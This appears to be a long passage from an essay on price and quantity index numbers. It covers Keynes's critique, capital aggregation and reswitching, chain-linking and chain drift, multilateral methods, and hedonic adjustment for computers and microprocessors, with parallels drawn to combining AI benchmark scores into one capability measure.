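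This approach is attractive partly because it gives a margin of error. Gorajek (2021) notes that its proponents have long thought it the best framework for estimating the uncertainty of an index. For bread, haircuts and software, Jevons's formula gives 0.87, with a range of 0.66 to 1.15 within one standard error. But the household knows all three prices exactly, so it's not obvious what this range means. The range is wide because the price of software halved while the others rose, and it expresses uncertainty about inflation only if a single inflation rate underlies all three price changes.

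John Maynard Keynes denied in 1930 that individual price changes scatter around a single true value. "There is no bull's eye," he wrote, and Jevons was "pursuing a mirage". He objected first that price changes are not independent. If bread becomes dearer and people spend more on it, they have less to spend on other things, which affects those prices too. The size of these effects depends on how much people spend on each good, so a statistician cannot describe the errors without knowing this. Jevons and Edgeworth had ignored it by using unweighted averages.

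Different indices of wholesale prices agreed fairly well, which defenders of the approach could cite as support, but they agreed because they sampled similar goods. When Keynes compared wholesale with consumer prices, he found that they could diverge widely, even over long periods. Later data support him. According to Diewert, over the last five decades prices in rich countries rose slowest for internationally traded goods, faster for capital goods, faster again for consumer goods and fastest for land. Wages also rose faster than consumer prices. Random errors around a common rate should not keep the same order for fifty years.

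Weighting answers part of the objection. Walsh had already pointed out that one price quotation may represent a hundred dollars' worth of goods and another a million. In 1967 the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil turned this into a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin to choose one of two periods, picks a dollar of that period's spending at random, and notes the logarithm of the price relative of whatever the dollar bought. The average over many draws approaches the logarithm of the Törnqvist index.

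This answers the objection about importance well and makes the population behind the average explicit. But it succeeds partly by giving up Jevons's claim, since Theil's average describes how prices changed for a defined set of purchases and would exist even if no common force had moved them. The approach also does not settle which formula to use. Gorajek finds that a more complete version can justify every index formula, because a statistician can choose a model of the errors to suit each one.

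Researchers who fit one capability number to many test scores use an argument of the same form. The closest parallel is what Diewert calls the time product dummy approach, which treats the logarithm of each price as the sum of a term for the period, a term for the product and an error. If we replace periods with AI models and products with benchmarks, the period term becomes a model's capability and the product term becomes the negative of a benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues' index has this structure, plus a curve that converts the result into an expected score.

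Keynes's objections apply fairly directly to AI benchmarks. A developer that trains a model mostly on code may raise its scores on every coding benchmark, so the errors are not independent. If half the benchmarks test coding, coding will have a large influence on the index even if users need little of it, and there is no spending from which to calculate Theil's weights. Two indices could also agree merely because they are built from similar benchmarks, as happened with the wholesale price indices.

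### When several goods can count as one

Showing that a group of goods behaves like a single good is harder than averaging their prices. If the group does behave this way, one number for it can replace the separate quantities in an explanation of what people buy or what firms produce.

The British economist John Hicks showed that we can treat several goods as one if their prices always move in proportion, a result called the composite commodity theorem. Suppose a kilogram of coffee always costs twice as much as a kilogram of tea, even when both prices change. Then we can count each kilogram of coffee as two of tea and treat "hot drinks" as one good with one price, since a buyer choosing between hot drinks and everything else needs to know only that price. The theorem holds whatever the buyer's tastes, but prices rarely move in proportion for long. Bread and calls, for example, went from trading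 one for one to trading one for four.

Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, put the condition on tastes or technology instead. A group of inputs can be treated as a single input if the rate at which one member replaces another does not depend on anything outside the group, a condition economists call separability. If i and j are in the group and h is not, the ratio of the marginal products of i and j must stay the same when the amount of h changes.

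A workshop's robots and toolkits cannot always be combined into a single number. With fifty workers, ten extra toolkits might make up for the loss of one robot. With two workers, the extra toolkits would lie unused, and no number of them would replace the robot. No single "quantity of equipment" can therefore determine what the workshop can produce, because no rate for converting toolkits into robots holds at both staffing levels.

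Exact separability is very rare. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, show that even where it holds, a tiny change can break it, such as the arrival of one small firm that uses one input from the group and one from outside. This is as true of labour as of machinery. Economists worried less about labour because they thought hours of work were a natural unit, which assumes that an hour of one person's work can replace anyone else's.

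Baqaee and Farhi also prove that any group of inputs can be combined to a first approximation if each input is weighted by its share of income. The error shrinks with the square of the change, so it is tiny for small changes. An aggregate with these weights can therefore be quite accurate from one year to the next and still be badly wrong when used to compare very different economies.

### The amount of capital

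Capital has fared worst as an aggregate. Economists often write a country's output as Y = F(K, L), where L is labour and K is capital, meaning all its machines, buildings and unfinished goods. In 1953 Joan Robinson, of the University of Cambridge, complained that teachers hurried students past this formula, hoping they would "forget to ask in what units K is measured". Her article started a dispute of about twenty years between economists at Cambridge and others led by Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

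Money is the obvious unit for measuring capital, but a machine's value in money depends on the interest rate. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) explains that this value is either what the machine cost to make or the present value of what it will produce. Making the machine and using it both take time, so either calculation has to include interest. Many economists wanted to use the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate, on the theory that interest falls as capital becomes more plentiful. That explanation is circular, because they would have needed the interest rate to measure the quantity of capital.

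Samuelson gave the standard example in *A Summing Up* (1966). There are two ways to make a bottle of champagne from labour and free grapes. Technique A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. If a unit of labour costs 1 and the interest rate per period is r, the costs are:

Cost of A = 7(1 + r)²

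Cost of B = 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Setting the two equal and dividing by (1 + r) gives 2(1 + r)² − 7(1 + r) + 6 = 0, whose solutions are r = 50 percent and r = 100 percent.

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
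| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

Without interest, A is cheaper because it needs less labour. At moderate rates, B is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and bears interest for only one period. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because B's first 2 units bear compound interest for three periods.

Now suppose each technique had a definite amount of capital, and firms moved to the one with more capital as interest fell. When the rate falls below 100 percent, firms switch from A to B, so B must have more capital. When it falls below 50 percent, they switch back to A, so A must have more. No ranking of the two techniques by capital fits both switches. Economists call the return to A "reswitching."

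Valuing the capital in money doesn't help. Suppose a firm finishes one bottle every period and values its unfinished goods at their labour cost plus interest, just after paying that period's wages. With technique A, capital per unit of labour is worth 2 at zero interest, 2.5 at 50 percent and 3 at 100 percent, although the barrels in the cellar are the same. With technique B, it is worth 2.5 at 100 percent. So when the interest rate drops just below 100 percent and the firm switches from A to B, capital per unit of labour falls from 3 to 2.5, whereas the theory predicts a rise.

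The length of a period is arbitrary, so interest rates of 50 and 100 percent per period need not be absurd. If a period is ten years, they amount to about 4.1 and 7.2 percent a year.

### Why economists kept using it

Samuelson conceded that the simple theory of capital and interest could not be universally valid, but economists went on using aggregate capital. Baqaee and Farhi say the English side won the theoretical argument but arguably failed to change practice, since nearly all the standard models of growth and business cycles still contain an aggregate production function. Those models need little data, and the critics had no equally convenient alternative. Solow defended aggregate capital as an approximation that captures the main features of growth, though he thought there was no hope of meeting the exact conditions for aggregation.

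Another defence is that reswitching is unusual. According to *Neoclassical growth models, the Cambridge controversy* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Copenhagen, the standard reply was that it occurs only in specially constructed cases. Kersting and Schefold (2021) report that both theory and data now indicate that such anomalies are rare in large economic systems. This supports using the aggregate, because economists who rely on it will seldom get the direction of a change wrong in the way Samuelson's example shows. But separability can also fail without reswitching, and we can infer little about the size of those failures from the rarity of reswitching.

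The most common defence is empirical. Production functions with only capital and labour often fit national data closely. Franklin Fisher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commending Felipe and McCombie's *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change*, called this fit a tautology. The argument starts from an accounting identity: the value of output equals total wages plus total profits. In growth rates, if labour receives 70 percent of income, then

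growth of output = 0.7 × (growth of wage rate + growth of labour) + 0.3 × (growth of profit rate + growth of capital)

For example, if hourly wages grow by 2 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent while the profit rate stays the same, output must grow by 3 percent. This follows from accounting alone, so it would hold with any technology. But if labor's 70 percent share is stable and wage and profit rates follow a smooth trend, the same equation takes exactly the form of the most popular production function, the Cobb–Douglas function AK^0.3L^0.7, and the trend appears as technical progress. A regression would then fit very well even if no true aggregate of capital existed.

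The critics seem right that a close fit is poor evidence here. The identity alone doesn't guarantee the fit, because income shares also have to be stable. A defender could say that the production function explains this stability, but it could have other causes. A better test would use predictions that the accounts don't already imply, such as what happens to wages after a sudden change in the number of workers. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, examined the usual reasons for still using these functions and found none of them valid. That may be too harsh on Solow's claim to have a rough approximation, but anyone who makes the claim should be able to say how large the error is.

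### An index for each question

Economists wanted to use capital to explain something, so it had to behave like a single input. A consumer price index can simply measure what a particular basket costs, which requires no common inflation rate and no theory of utility. Instead of the bull's eye, Keynes proposed a set of definite price levels, each suited to a different inquiry. Edgeworth, whom Keynes was attacking, had ended up close to this view. Cruz e Silva and Almeida recount that his last published words on index numbers, five months before his death, were a plea for pluralism.

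Official statistics follow this advice. The United States adjusts Social Security pensions with a version of the consumer price index weighted by the spending of wage-earner and clerical-worker households. Because most pensioners no longer work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also calculates an experimental index for people aged 62 and over, who spend a larger share of their money on medical care. For compensation, whose purchases the index describes matters more than whether it tracks the cost of a fixed basket or a fixed standard of living.

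A central bank wants to know where inflation is heading. The Federal Reserve sets its 2 percent target using the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which also covers medical care paid for by employers and the government. Its officials also watch a version that excludes food and energy, because those prices swing widely and often reverse. That version would be a poor index for adjusting pensions, since pensioners have to buy food and energy.

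The deflator used to calculate real GDP has to cover the same goods as the money total it adjusts. Spending on machines has to be adjusted using machine prices, and GDP as a whole using the prices of what the country produces. If imported oil becomes more expensive, household bills and the consumer price index rise, but the GDP deflator does not rise directly, because the country did not produce the oil.

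A purpose can therefore justify an index that fails as a general measure of inflation, provided it is specific enough to determine the weights. The question "How capable is this model?" is too broad to determine them. Suppose one model scores 90 percent on a coding test and 60 percent on a translation test, another scores 70 and 85, and a percentage point is worth the same on either test. A firm whose work is four-fifths coding and one-fifth translation would rate the first model 84 and the second 73. A firm with the opposite mix would rate them 66 and 82. Each firm has a good reason to use its own weights and no reason to use the other's.

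## Chain-linking and drift

Even when an index's purpose determines its weights, the weights go out of date because people buy different things as prices change. Suppose an economy makes only food and computers. In year 0 it makes 100 units of each, and every unit costs 1. Each year, the price of a computer halves and the output of computers doubles, while the price and output of food stay the same. Buyers therefore spend 100 a year on each.

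| Year | Computer price | Computers | Food | Output at year 0 prices | Chained output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 300 (+50%) | 283 (+41%) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 500 (+67%) | 400 (+41%) |
| 3 | 0.125 | 800 | 100 | 900 (+80%) | 566 (+41%) |

The same changes occur every year, yet measured growth at year 0 prices rises from 50 to 80 percent. Computers are still valued at their year 0 price of 1, although their actual price has since fallen. By year 3 they therefore make up eight-ninths of measured output but only half of spending. Growth in the third year would be 33 percent at year 3 prices.

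### Many short comparisons

Chain-linking replaces one comparison of distant periods with many comparisons of neighbouring ones:

Chained index from 0 to T = P(0, 1) × P(1, 2) × … × P(T − 1, T)

Each P is an ordinary index, such as Laspeyres or Fisher, and uses the prices and quantities of only two neighbouring periods. The last column of the table chains Fisher quantity indices. Each year, output rises by 50 percent at the previous year's prices and by 33 percent at the current year's, so each link is √(1.5 × 1.333), or 1.414.

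Chaining also brings the results of different formulas closer together. If we compare year 3 directly with year 0, the Laspeyres price index is 0.56 and the Paasche index is 0.22. If we chain them year by year, they are 0.42 and 0.30. The Fisher index is 0.35 either way. The 2004 edition of the international consumer price manual recommended chaining partly for this reason, and partly because neighbouring months have more products in common than distant ones (Diewert 2021, *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*).

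### The American change of 1996

Until 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, valued each year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, a paper on the US national accounts, shows how much the choice of base year mattered by then. He calculated growth in 1998 four times from the same output data:

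| Base year for prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

These figures probably understate the problem, because Whelan used broader categories of goods than BEA does. With 1992 prices, his method gave 5.5 percent growth, while BEA's fixed-price estimate was 6.6 percent.

Computers caused most of the trouble with using fixed base-year prices. In 1985 BEA began using computer prices adjusted for improvements in speed and capacity, and these prices fell enormously. Steindel, in *Chain-weighting*, cites "the spectacular fall in computer prices" as the main example of the shifts that made the old method untenable. At 1970 prices, the computing power that Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth a huge sum, but hardly anyone would have bought it at those prices.

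Nobody would have published the 37 percent figure, because BEA moved its base year forward about every five years. The more relevant comparison, between 1990 and 1995 prices, implies that a routine change of base year would have cut reported growth for 1998 by two percentage points. Moving the base year forward also made estimates for earlier decades worse, because it valued their output at much later prices.

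Under the new method, BEA calculates each year's growth with the weights of that year and the year before, using the Fisher formula, and multiplies the results together. The choice of base year no longer affects growth and determines only the year in which real and nominal GDP are equal.

### Parts that exceed the whole

The drawback of this improvement is that the components of chained GDP do not add up to the total. In year 3 of the invented economy, computers are worth 800 in year 0 dollars and food 100, but chained output is only 566. Subtracting computers from the total to find food output would give −234 instead of 100.

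Analysts made this kind of mistake with the American data. Real GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1996 to 1998. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy seem to have grown by only 2.1 percent a year. When Whelan chained the rest of the economy correctly, he got 3.2 percent, so computers had added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth rather than the 1.7 implied by subtraction.

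Chained real values also can't be used to calculate shares, because the components don't add up to the total. In 1998, the real values of the 24 categories of business equipment investment added up to 15 percent more than the chained total. For 1960, far from the base year of 1992, the excess was 46 percent. The ratio of real investment in information-processing equipment to real equipment investment rose from 7 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 1998, while that equipment's share of actual spending rose from 22 to 34 percent.

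Whelan recommends using shares of nominal spending for questions about where money goes. For questions about growth, he recommends BEA's published contributions, which divide each year's growth rate among the components and add up to the total. These cover most needs, though users must stop treating real GDP as a sum from which they can subtract components. The old measure allowed subtraction, but its shares depended on an arbitrary choice of base year. Information-processing equipment was 48 percent of real equipment investment in 1998 at 1992 prices and 85 percent at 1960 prices.

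### The Divisia integral

As the links get shorter, a chained index approaches an integral that the French economist François Divisia proposed in the 1920s. Diewert counts it as one of five distinct early approaches to index numbers. For prices it is

ln(P at T / P at 0) = ∫ Σ sᵢ(t) d ln pᵢ(t)

where sᵢ(t) is good i's share of spending at time t and the integral runs from 0 to T. At every instant, the index grows by the average of all proportional price changes, weighted by what people are spending at that instant. The quantity index has the same form, d ln Q = Σ sᵢ d ln qᵢ. The two together account for all growth in spending, because spending on a good grows by the growth of its price plus the growth of its quantity.

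Since the shares can change along the way, the result may depend on the path that prices and quantities take between 0 and T, not only on where they start and finish. Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, showed that for the result not to depend on the path, buyers must choose as if they were maximizing a single, unchanging function f(q) that doubles whenever all quantities double.

As in the proof that the Fisher index is exact, each good's price divided by total spending equals its marginal utility divided by total utility, f. Multiplying both sides by the quantity bought turns the left side into the good's share of spending and the right side into the percentage by which f rises when the buyer gets 1 percent more of that good. The growth of quantities, weighted by spending shares, therefore equals the growth of f. Adding up this growth over time gives ln f at the end minus ln f at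 the start, because the intermediate values cancel.

The food-and-computers economy meets the condition with f = √(computers × food), which rises from 100 to 283 in three years, exactly matching chained output. Real households don't meet it because their preferences are not homothetic, meaning that their spending shares change with income even when prices stay the same. Oulton's *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* sets out a way to calculate cost-of-living indices without assuming homothetic preferences. Rising incomes change spending shares slowly, so the resulting error in an annual index should usually build up slowly too, whereas supermarket sales can cause a much larger error in a month.

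### Prices that go down and come back

Suppose a household buys 10 units of good B in every period, always at a price of 1. In period 0, good A also costs 1, and the household buys 10 units. In period 1, a shop cuts the price of A to 0.5, and the household buys 30. In period 2, the price returns to 1, but the household still has plenty left and buys only 2. In period 3, the price is still 1, and the household buys 10 again.

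| Period | Price of A | A bought | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.905 |

The first Laspeyres link uses the old basket of 10 and 10, whose cost falls from 20 to 15, a ratio of 0.75. The second uses the sale basket of 30 and 10, whose cost rises from 25 to 40, a ratio of 1.60. Their product is 1.20, or 20 percent inflation, although every price is back where it began. The Fisher links are 0.685 and 1.321, which multiply to 0.905, a fall of nearly 10 percent. Economists call this chain drift. The drift is permanent because no price changes between periods 2 and 3, so the last link is 1 for every formula.

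The chained Laspeyres index drifts even if the household never stocks up. If the household had gone back to buying 10 of A as soon as the sale ended, the chained Laspeyres index would still have been 1.20, but the chained Fisher index would have returned to exactly 1, since Fisher passes the time reversal test. Stocking up makes the chained Fisher index drift downward, because the fall in A's price gets more weight than the equally large rise. A's share of spending is 50 percent before the sale, 60 percent during it and 17 percent just after. The fall gets a weight of about 55 percent, the average of the first two shares, and the rise gets about 38 percent, the average of the last two. The index can also drift upward if buyers react late, so that purchases of A peak as its price is rising again and the rise gets more weight than the fall.

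Scanner data, which record sales at shop tills, made the problem obvious. Diewert mentions a Dutch detergent that sold about a thousand times its usual volume at half price. In *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009) calculated indices for 19 kinds of groceries from more than 100 Australian supermarkets over 15 months. For toilet paper, the chained Fisher index rose by 0.43 percent with quarterly links, but fell by 1.39 percent with monthly links and by 20.14 percent with weekly links. The chained Laspeyres index rose by 6.71 percent with quarterly links and by 11,855 percent with weekly links. The weekly figures are clearly wrong, since toilet paper did not become a hundred times more expensive for shoppers.

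Linking a chained index more often does not always make it more accurate, although the Divisia integral might suggest that it would. The integral uses spending in each short interval as a guide to what people want, but someone who buys six months of detergent in one week does not use it all that week.

### Fewer links, or all of them at once

The simplest remedy is to link less often. A direct comparison of period 2 with period 0 gives 1.00 for both Laspeyres and Fisher. Averaging prices and adding up quantities over a quarter also smooths out most temporary discounts. But Ivancic and colleagues found that monthly periods, and sometimes even quarterly ones, were too short to remove the downward drift, and a basket fixed for longer starts to become outdated again. Diewert considers two other remedies. Weighting by a past year's spending usually biases an index by 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points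 a year, because it ignores substitution. Using no weights counts products that hardly anyone buys as much as milk.

Multilateral methods instead compare all the periods in a set together. Statisticians developed them to compare prices across countries, which have no natural order in which to chain them. The best known is GEKS, after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. To compare periods 0 and t, it goes from one to the other through every period l in the set and takes the geometric mean of the results. With M periods and Fisher indices P,

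GEKS(0, t) = [Π P(0, l) × P(l, t)]^(1/M)

where Π multiplies over all M choices of l. This makes the results circular, so chaining GEKS comparisons gives the same answer as comparing the end points directly.

With data for periods 0 to 2, GEKS averages three routes from period 0 to period 2. The routes through period 0 and period 2 are both the direct comparison, which gives 1, while the route through the sale in period 1 gives 0.905. The geometric mean of the three is 0.967, so GEKS removes about two-thirds of the drift. The result still isn't 1 because the household bought less of A than before. When period 3 is added, with both prices and purchases back to normal, GEKS gives exactly 1 for that period.

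However, adding period 3 also changes the earlier results. There are now four routes. The figure for period 2 rises from 0.967 to 0.975 and the figure for period 1 falls from 0.708 to 0.702, even though nothing new has happened in either period. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) describe this as a rewriting of history, which is a serious drawback for a consumer price index.

Ivancic and colleagues therefore proposed a rolling window. Each month, the statistician runs GEKS on the latest 13 months, takes only the change between the last two, and attaches it to the published series. Earlier figures don't change. With a window of three periods instead of 13, the household's published index would be 1.00, 0.708, 0.967 and 1.00. The final value happens to be correct here. But splicing makes the series a chain again, and Fox and colleagues warn that some drift can return, though not explosive drift.

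A splicing rule can attach the new results at the second period of the old window, in its middle, or at every overlapping period and take the average. Diewert thinks the average is probably safest. In *Multilateral index number methods for Consumer Price Statistics*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell also preferred it, together with a close relative of GEKS built on Törnqvist indices. In 2025, after studying 178 categories of groceries and similar goods, Fox and colleagues still wrote that no method was universally accepted.

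### Which figures may change later

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does not routinely revise its headline consumer price index, apart from seasonal adjustments. Landlords, employers and the government use the index to set rents, wages and pensions, and it would be hard to recalculate those payments after each revision. The Bureau can publish a final figure immediately because the index's weights come from spending in earlier years.

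The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a chained consumer price index, which accounts for people switching between categories of goods. Calculating it requires spending data for the current month as well as the month before, and these take many months to collect, so the Bureau publishes preliminary figures and revises them later. US income tax brackets have followed the chained index since 2018, but the law has to specify which published figure counts. The revised series is better for measuring how fast prices rose ten years ago, but a slightly biased index that isn't revised may be preferable for a contract that has to settle next month.

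### Bortkiewicz's objection

Some statisticians have rejected chaining altogether. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz did so in a series of German articles in the 1920s. *Bortkiewicz on Chain Indices and Irving Fisher's Reversal Tests* (von der Lippe, 2015) explains and defends his position. In one of Bortkiewicz's examples, two goods cost 2 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 6 and 3 over three periods. Both prices have tripled by the end, so the direct Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices are all 3. With the quantities he chose, the chained versions are 2.18, 2.26 and 2.22, respectively.

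His explanation was that chaining brings in a "foreign element", the prices and quantities of the periods in between, when the question concerned only the first and last periods. A direct index also measures every year against the same base, which a chain index does not. Two dates have only one direct Fisher comparison but many chained ones, because linking every year can give a different result from linking every second year. Von der Lippe (2010), in *Neuere Entwicklungen in der Preisstatistik und Indextheorie*, had already described the official move to chain indices as a break with a German tradition of "pure" price comparison.

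Supporters of chaining can reply that a fixed base is a less constant standard than it appears. Whelan asks what is so special about the base year, and his four growth rates for 1998 show that fixed-base growth also depends on an outside factor, the prices of whichever year the statistician picked. A direct comparison between two dates also has to rely on goods sold at both, and that group shrinks as products disappear.

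The best way to judge between the two sides is to use Bortkiewicz's result that the gap between a chained and a direct Laspeyres index depends on a covariance. If the goods whose purchases have grown most since the start are also the ones whose prices rise most in the next link, the chained index ends up above the direct one. This happens after a sale, when purchases of A have tripled and its price doubles. The formula gives exactly the 20 percent by which the chained index overshoots. If those goods instead keep getting cheaper, as computers did, the chained index ends up below the direct one. The chained index is then more accurate, because the direct Laspeyres index gives too little weight to the goods people now buy more of.

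Bortkiewicz thought it a severe drawback that no theory predicts the sign of this covariance. The drawback matters less when statisticians have price and quantity data, because they can calculate the covariance, or run the chain over a period when prices returned to their starting point and see whether the index did too. His objection seems decisive against weekly chains of supermarket prices but is much weaker against annual chains of GDP, where the largest price change of the period, in computers, went in one direction for decades. Statisticians still need to check if they use the Fisher index, since Bortkiewicz found on German wholesale prices that it does not always come closer to circularity than Laspeyres or Paasche alone.

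## Quality change and new products

Each link of a chained index compares products on sale in two neighbouring periods, but in some markets hardly any products are on sale in both. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (Pakes, 2003) found that, from 1995 to 1999, only about 15 percent of each year's personal computer models were still on sale a year later. When a faster computer replaces a discontinued one, statisticians have to decide how much of the price difference is due to inflation and how much to quality.

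### When the old model disappears

Suppose a shop sells three computers a year, and they differ only in speed.

| Computer | Speed | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | $200 | – |
| B | 2 | $400 | – |
| C | 4 | $800 | $800 |
| D | 2 | – | $200 |
| E | 8 | – | $800 |

The average price rises by 29 percent, from $467 to $600, but this is a poor measure of inflation because the shop now sells faster machines. Rodriguez (2026) describes a similar pattern in real notebook computers, whose average price has risen faster than matched-model indices because buyers have moved to more expensive models.

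A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both periods. Here that is only C, and its price has not changed, so the index stays at 1.00. But a buyer in year 2 can get B's speed for half of what B cost, or twice C's speed for the price of C.

In overlap pricing, the statistician brings in a new product while the old one is still on sale, using the old product's price up to that point and the new product's price afterwards. This treats the price gap between the two as the quality gap. In year 2, C and E both cost $800, so replacing C with E would treat them as equally good, and the index would again show no change. The method works better if sellers reprice old models. If the shop had cut C to $400 when E arrived, the index would have shown C's price falling by half, and the $400 gap between C and E would have been a reasonable value for E's extra speed.

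If the old and new products are never on sale together, statisticians can assume that the missing price moved like the prices of similar products that stayed on the market. In the invented shop, the similar product is C, whose price did not change, so this method would also show no change.

Explicit adjustment instead puts a money value on the difference in quality. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, give the example of a table that its maker switches from maple to oak. If the maple table cost $450, the oak one costs $520 and the better wood is worth $50, the pure price increase is $20, or 4.4 percent. Schneider, in *Quality Adjustment Overview*, lists production cost as one basis for such adjustments. This basis works for wood but less well for computers, because a faster machine may cost no more to make than the slower one it replaces. The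 American economist Edward Denison argued that improvements that add nothing to production cost should not count as extra output. That seems wrong for a statistician who wants to know what buyers get for their money.

Statisticians can also value a feature by how much more buyers pay for computers that have it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* put an extra megahertz of processor speed at $3.53 and an extra megabyte of memory at $1.69. At these values, a computer with 100 more megahertz and 64 more megabytes than its predecessor would be worth $461 more. If both cost $1,500, the price falls by 31 percent when the $461 is subtracted from the new price and by 24 percent when it is added to the old one. According to Pakes, the US producer price index adjusted the new price and the consumer price index adjusted the old one.

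### Regressing price on characteristics

Feature values like these come from a hedonic regression, which explains products' prices by their characteristics. Andrew Court introduced the method for cars in 1939, and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961. It can also produce a price index directly. In the time-dummy version, the statistician pools the products of several periods and estimates

ln pᵢₜ = α + Σ βₖxₖᵢ + δₜ + eᵢₜ

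where pᵢₜ is the price of product i in period t, xₖᵢ is the amount of characteristic k that it has, βₖ is the effect of that characteristic on the log of price, and eᵢₜ is an error. The period effect δₜ shows how much more or less a product with given characteristics costs in period t than in the starting period, whose effect is set to zero. The price index is e raised to the power δₜ.

In the time product dummy approach, a product sold in only one period doesn't affect the estimate of inflation, because the product's own term fits its price exactly. A hedonic regression replaces the product terms with measured characteristics, so products sold in only one period also contribute.

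In the invented shop, with speed in logarithms, the estimate of β is exactly 1, so price rises in proportion to speed. A unit of speed costs $200 in year 1. In year 2 it costs $100 in D and E but still $200 in C, and the geometric mean of the three is $126. The period effect is therefore ln(126/200), or −0.46, and the hedonic index falls by 37 percent. Without C in year 2, the index would fall by 50 percent. An unweighted regression gives C the same weight as D and E, although few people would buy C when E is faster and costs the same.

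Before 1985 the national accounts assumed that computer prices did not change. That year BEA introduced hedonic price adjustments for mainframes and peripherals. The research behind the new deflator, done jointly by government and IBM economists, found that hedonic prices of computer processors fell roughly twice as fast as matched-model prices from 1972 to 1984. Similar adjustments followed for personal computers in 1991 and semiconductors in 1996, according to Feenstra and Knittel's *Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*.

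Pakes found a larger gap for personal computers. His hedonic indices fell by about 16 to 18 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, while his matched-model indices barely changed. He attributes the gap to selection. Computers that disappear tend to be those whose features have lost most of their value, so the survivors understate how far prices fell. In 1998, when Intel's Pentium II made 92 percent of the older machines obsolete, many of the survivors were early Pentium II models that had risen in price. Pakes's preferred method estimates a separate regression for each period and uses the latest one to predict what the vanished computers would now cost.

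### Microprocessors

Microprocessors, the main chips in computers, may be the closest precedent for measuring AI progress, because economists have used performance benchmarks to adjust their prices. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) collected list prices for Intel's desktop chips from 2000 to 2013 and matched 177 models to scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times chips on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition.

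The official producer price index for chips, which used matched models, fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year over the whole period. If chips had stopped getting cheaper for a given quality, the list prices of new chips would have had to rise along with their performance.

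The official index went wrong because Intel began to cut the list prices of its existing chips less often. Intel had cut the price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, usually when faster chips arrived. The old chips' prices therefore fell roughly in line with the price of performance, and a matched-model index could measure progress without data on quality. Intel made such cuts on only about 60 percent of the models introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. Most chips were now like computer C. New chips offered more for the same money or less, but the index averaged only the nearly constant prices of the old ones.

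Byrne and his co-authors don't know why the list prices stopped falling. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips, which would make the list prices wrong. Or it may have charged the full list prices, in which case buyers would have moved to newer chips. Either way, list prices for older chips deserve less weight, but there were no sales figures to calculate the right weights. Byrne and his co-authors therefore prefer an index that uses only prices from each chip's first year on the market.

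| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

An index of 100 in 2009 would have fallen to about 78 by 2013 on the official measure and to about 11 on the preferred one.

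The last row shows that a hedonic index can also go wrong. It replaces SPEC scores with seven technical features, including clock speed, number of cores and cache size. Clock speed was a good guide to performance until about 2004. Then overheating stopped it from rising, and Intel improved performance by putting several cores on each chip and redesigning them. SPEC scores still rose by about 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, but the regression on features showed little improvement in quality and therefore a slower fall in prices.

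SPEC replaced its tests in 2006. This caused little trouble because each regression covered only two neighbouring years. Regressions up to 2005–2006 used the old tests, and later ones used the new tests. Only the estimated price changes had to be chained together, so nobody had to convert old scores into new ones.

The 42 percent figure also depends on how much more buyers paid for faster chips. If performance rises 29 percent a year while list prices fall 11 percent, the price per unit of performance falls roughly 31 percent. The hedonic index fell faster because the fastest chips sold at a large premium. In the regressions from 2006 onwards, a chip with a 10 percent higher SPEC score cost 22 to 31 percent more, so a doubling of the score counted as more than a quadrupling of quality. Some of that premium may reflect what Intel could charge the few buyers who needed the fastest chip. The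 study is strong evidence that the official index missed most of the price fall, but the exact rate is less certain.

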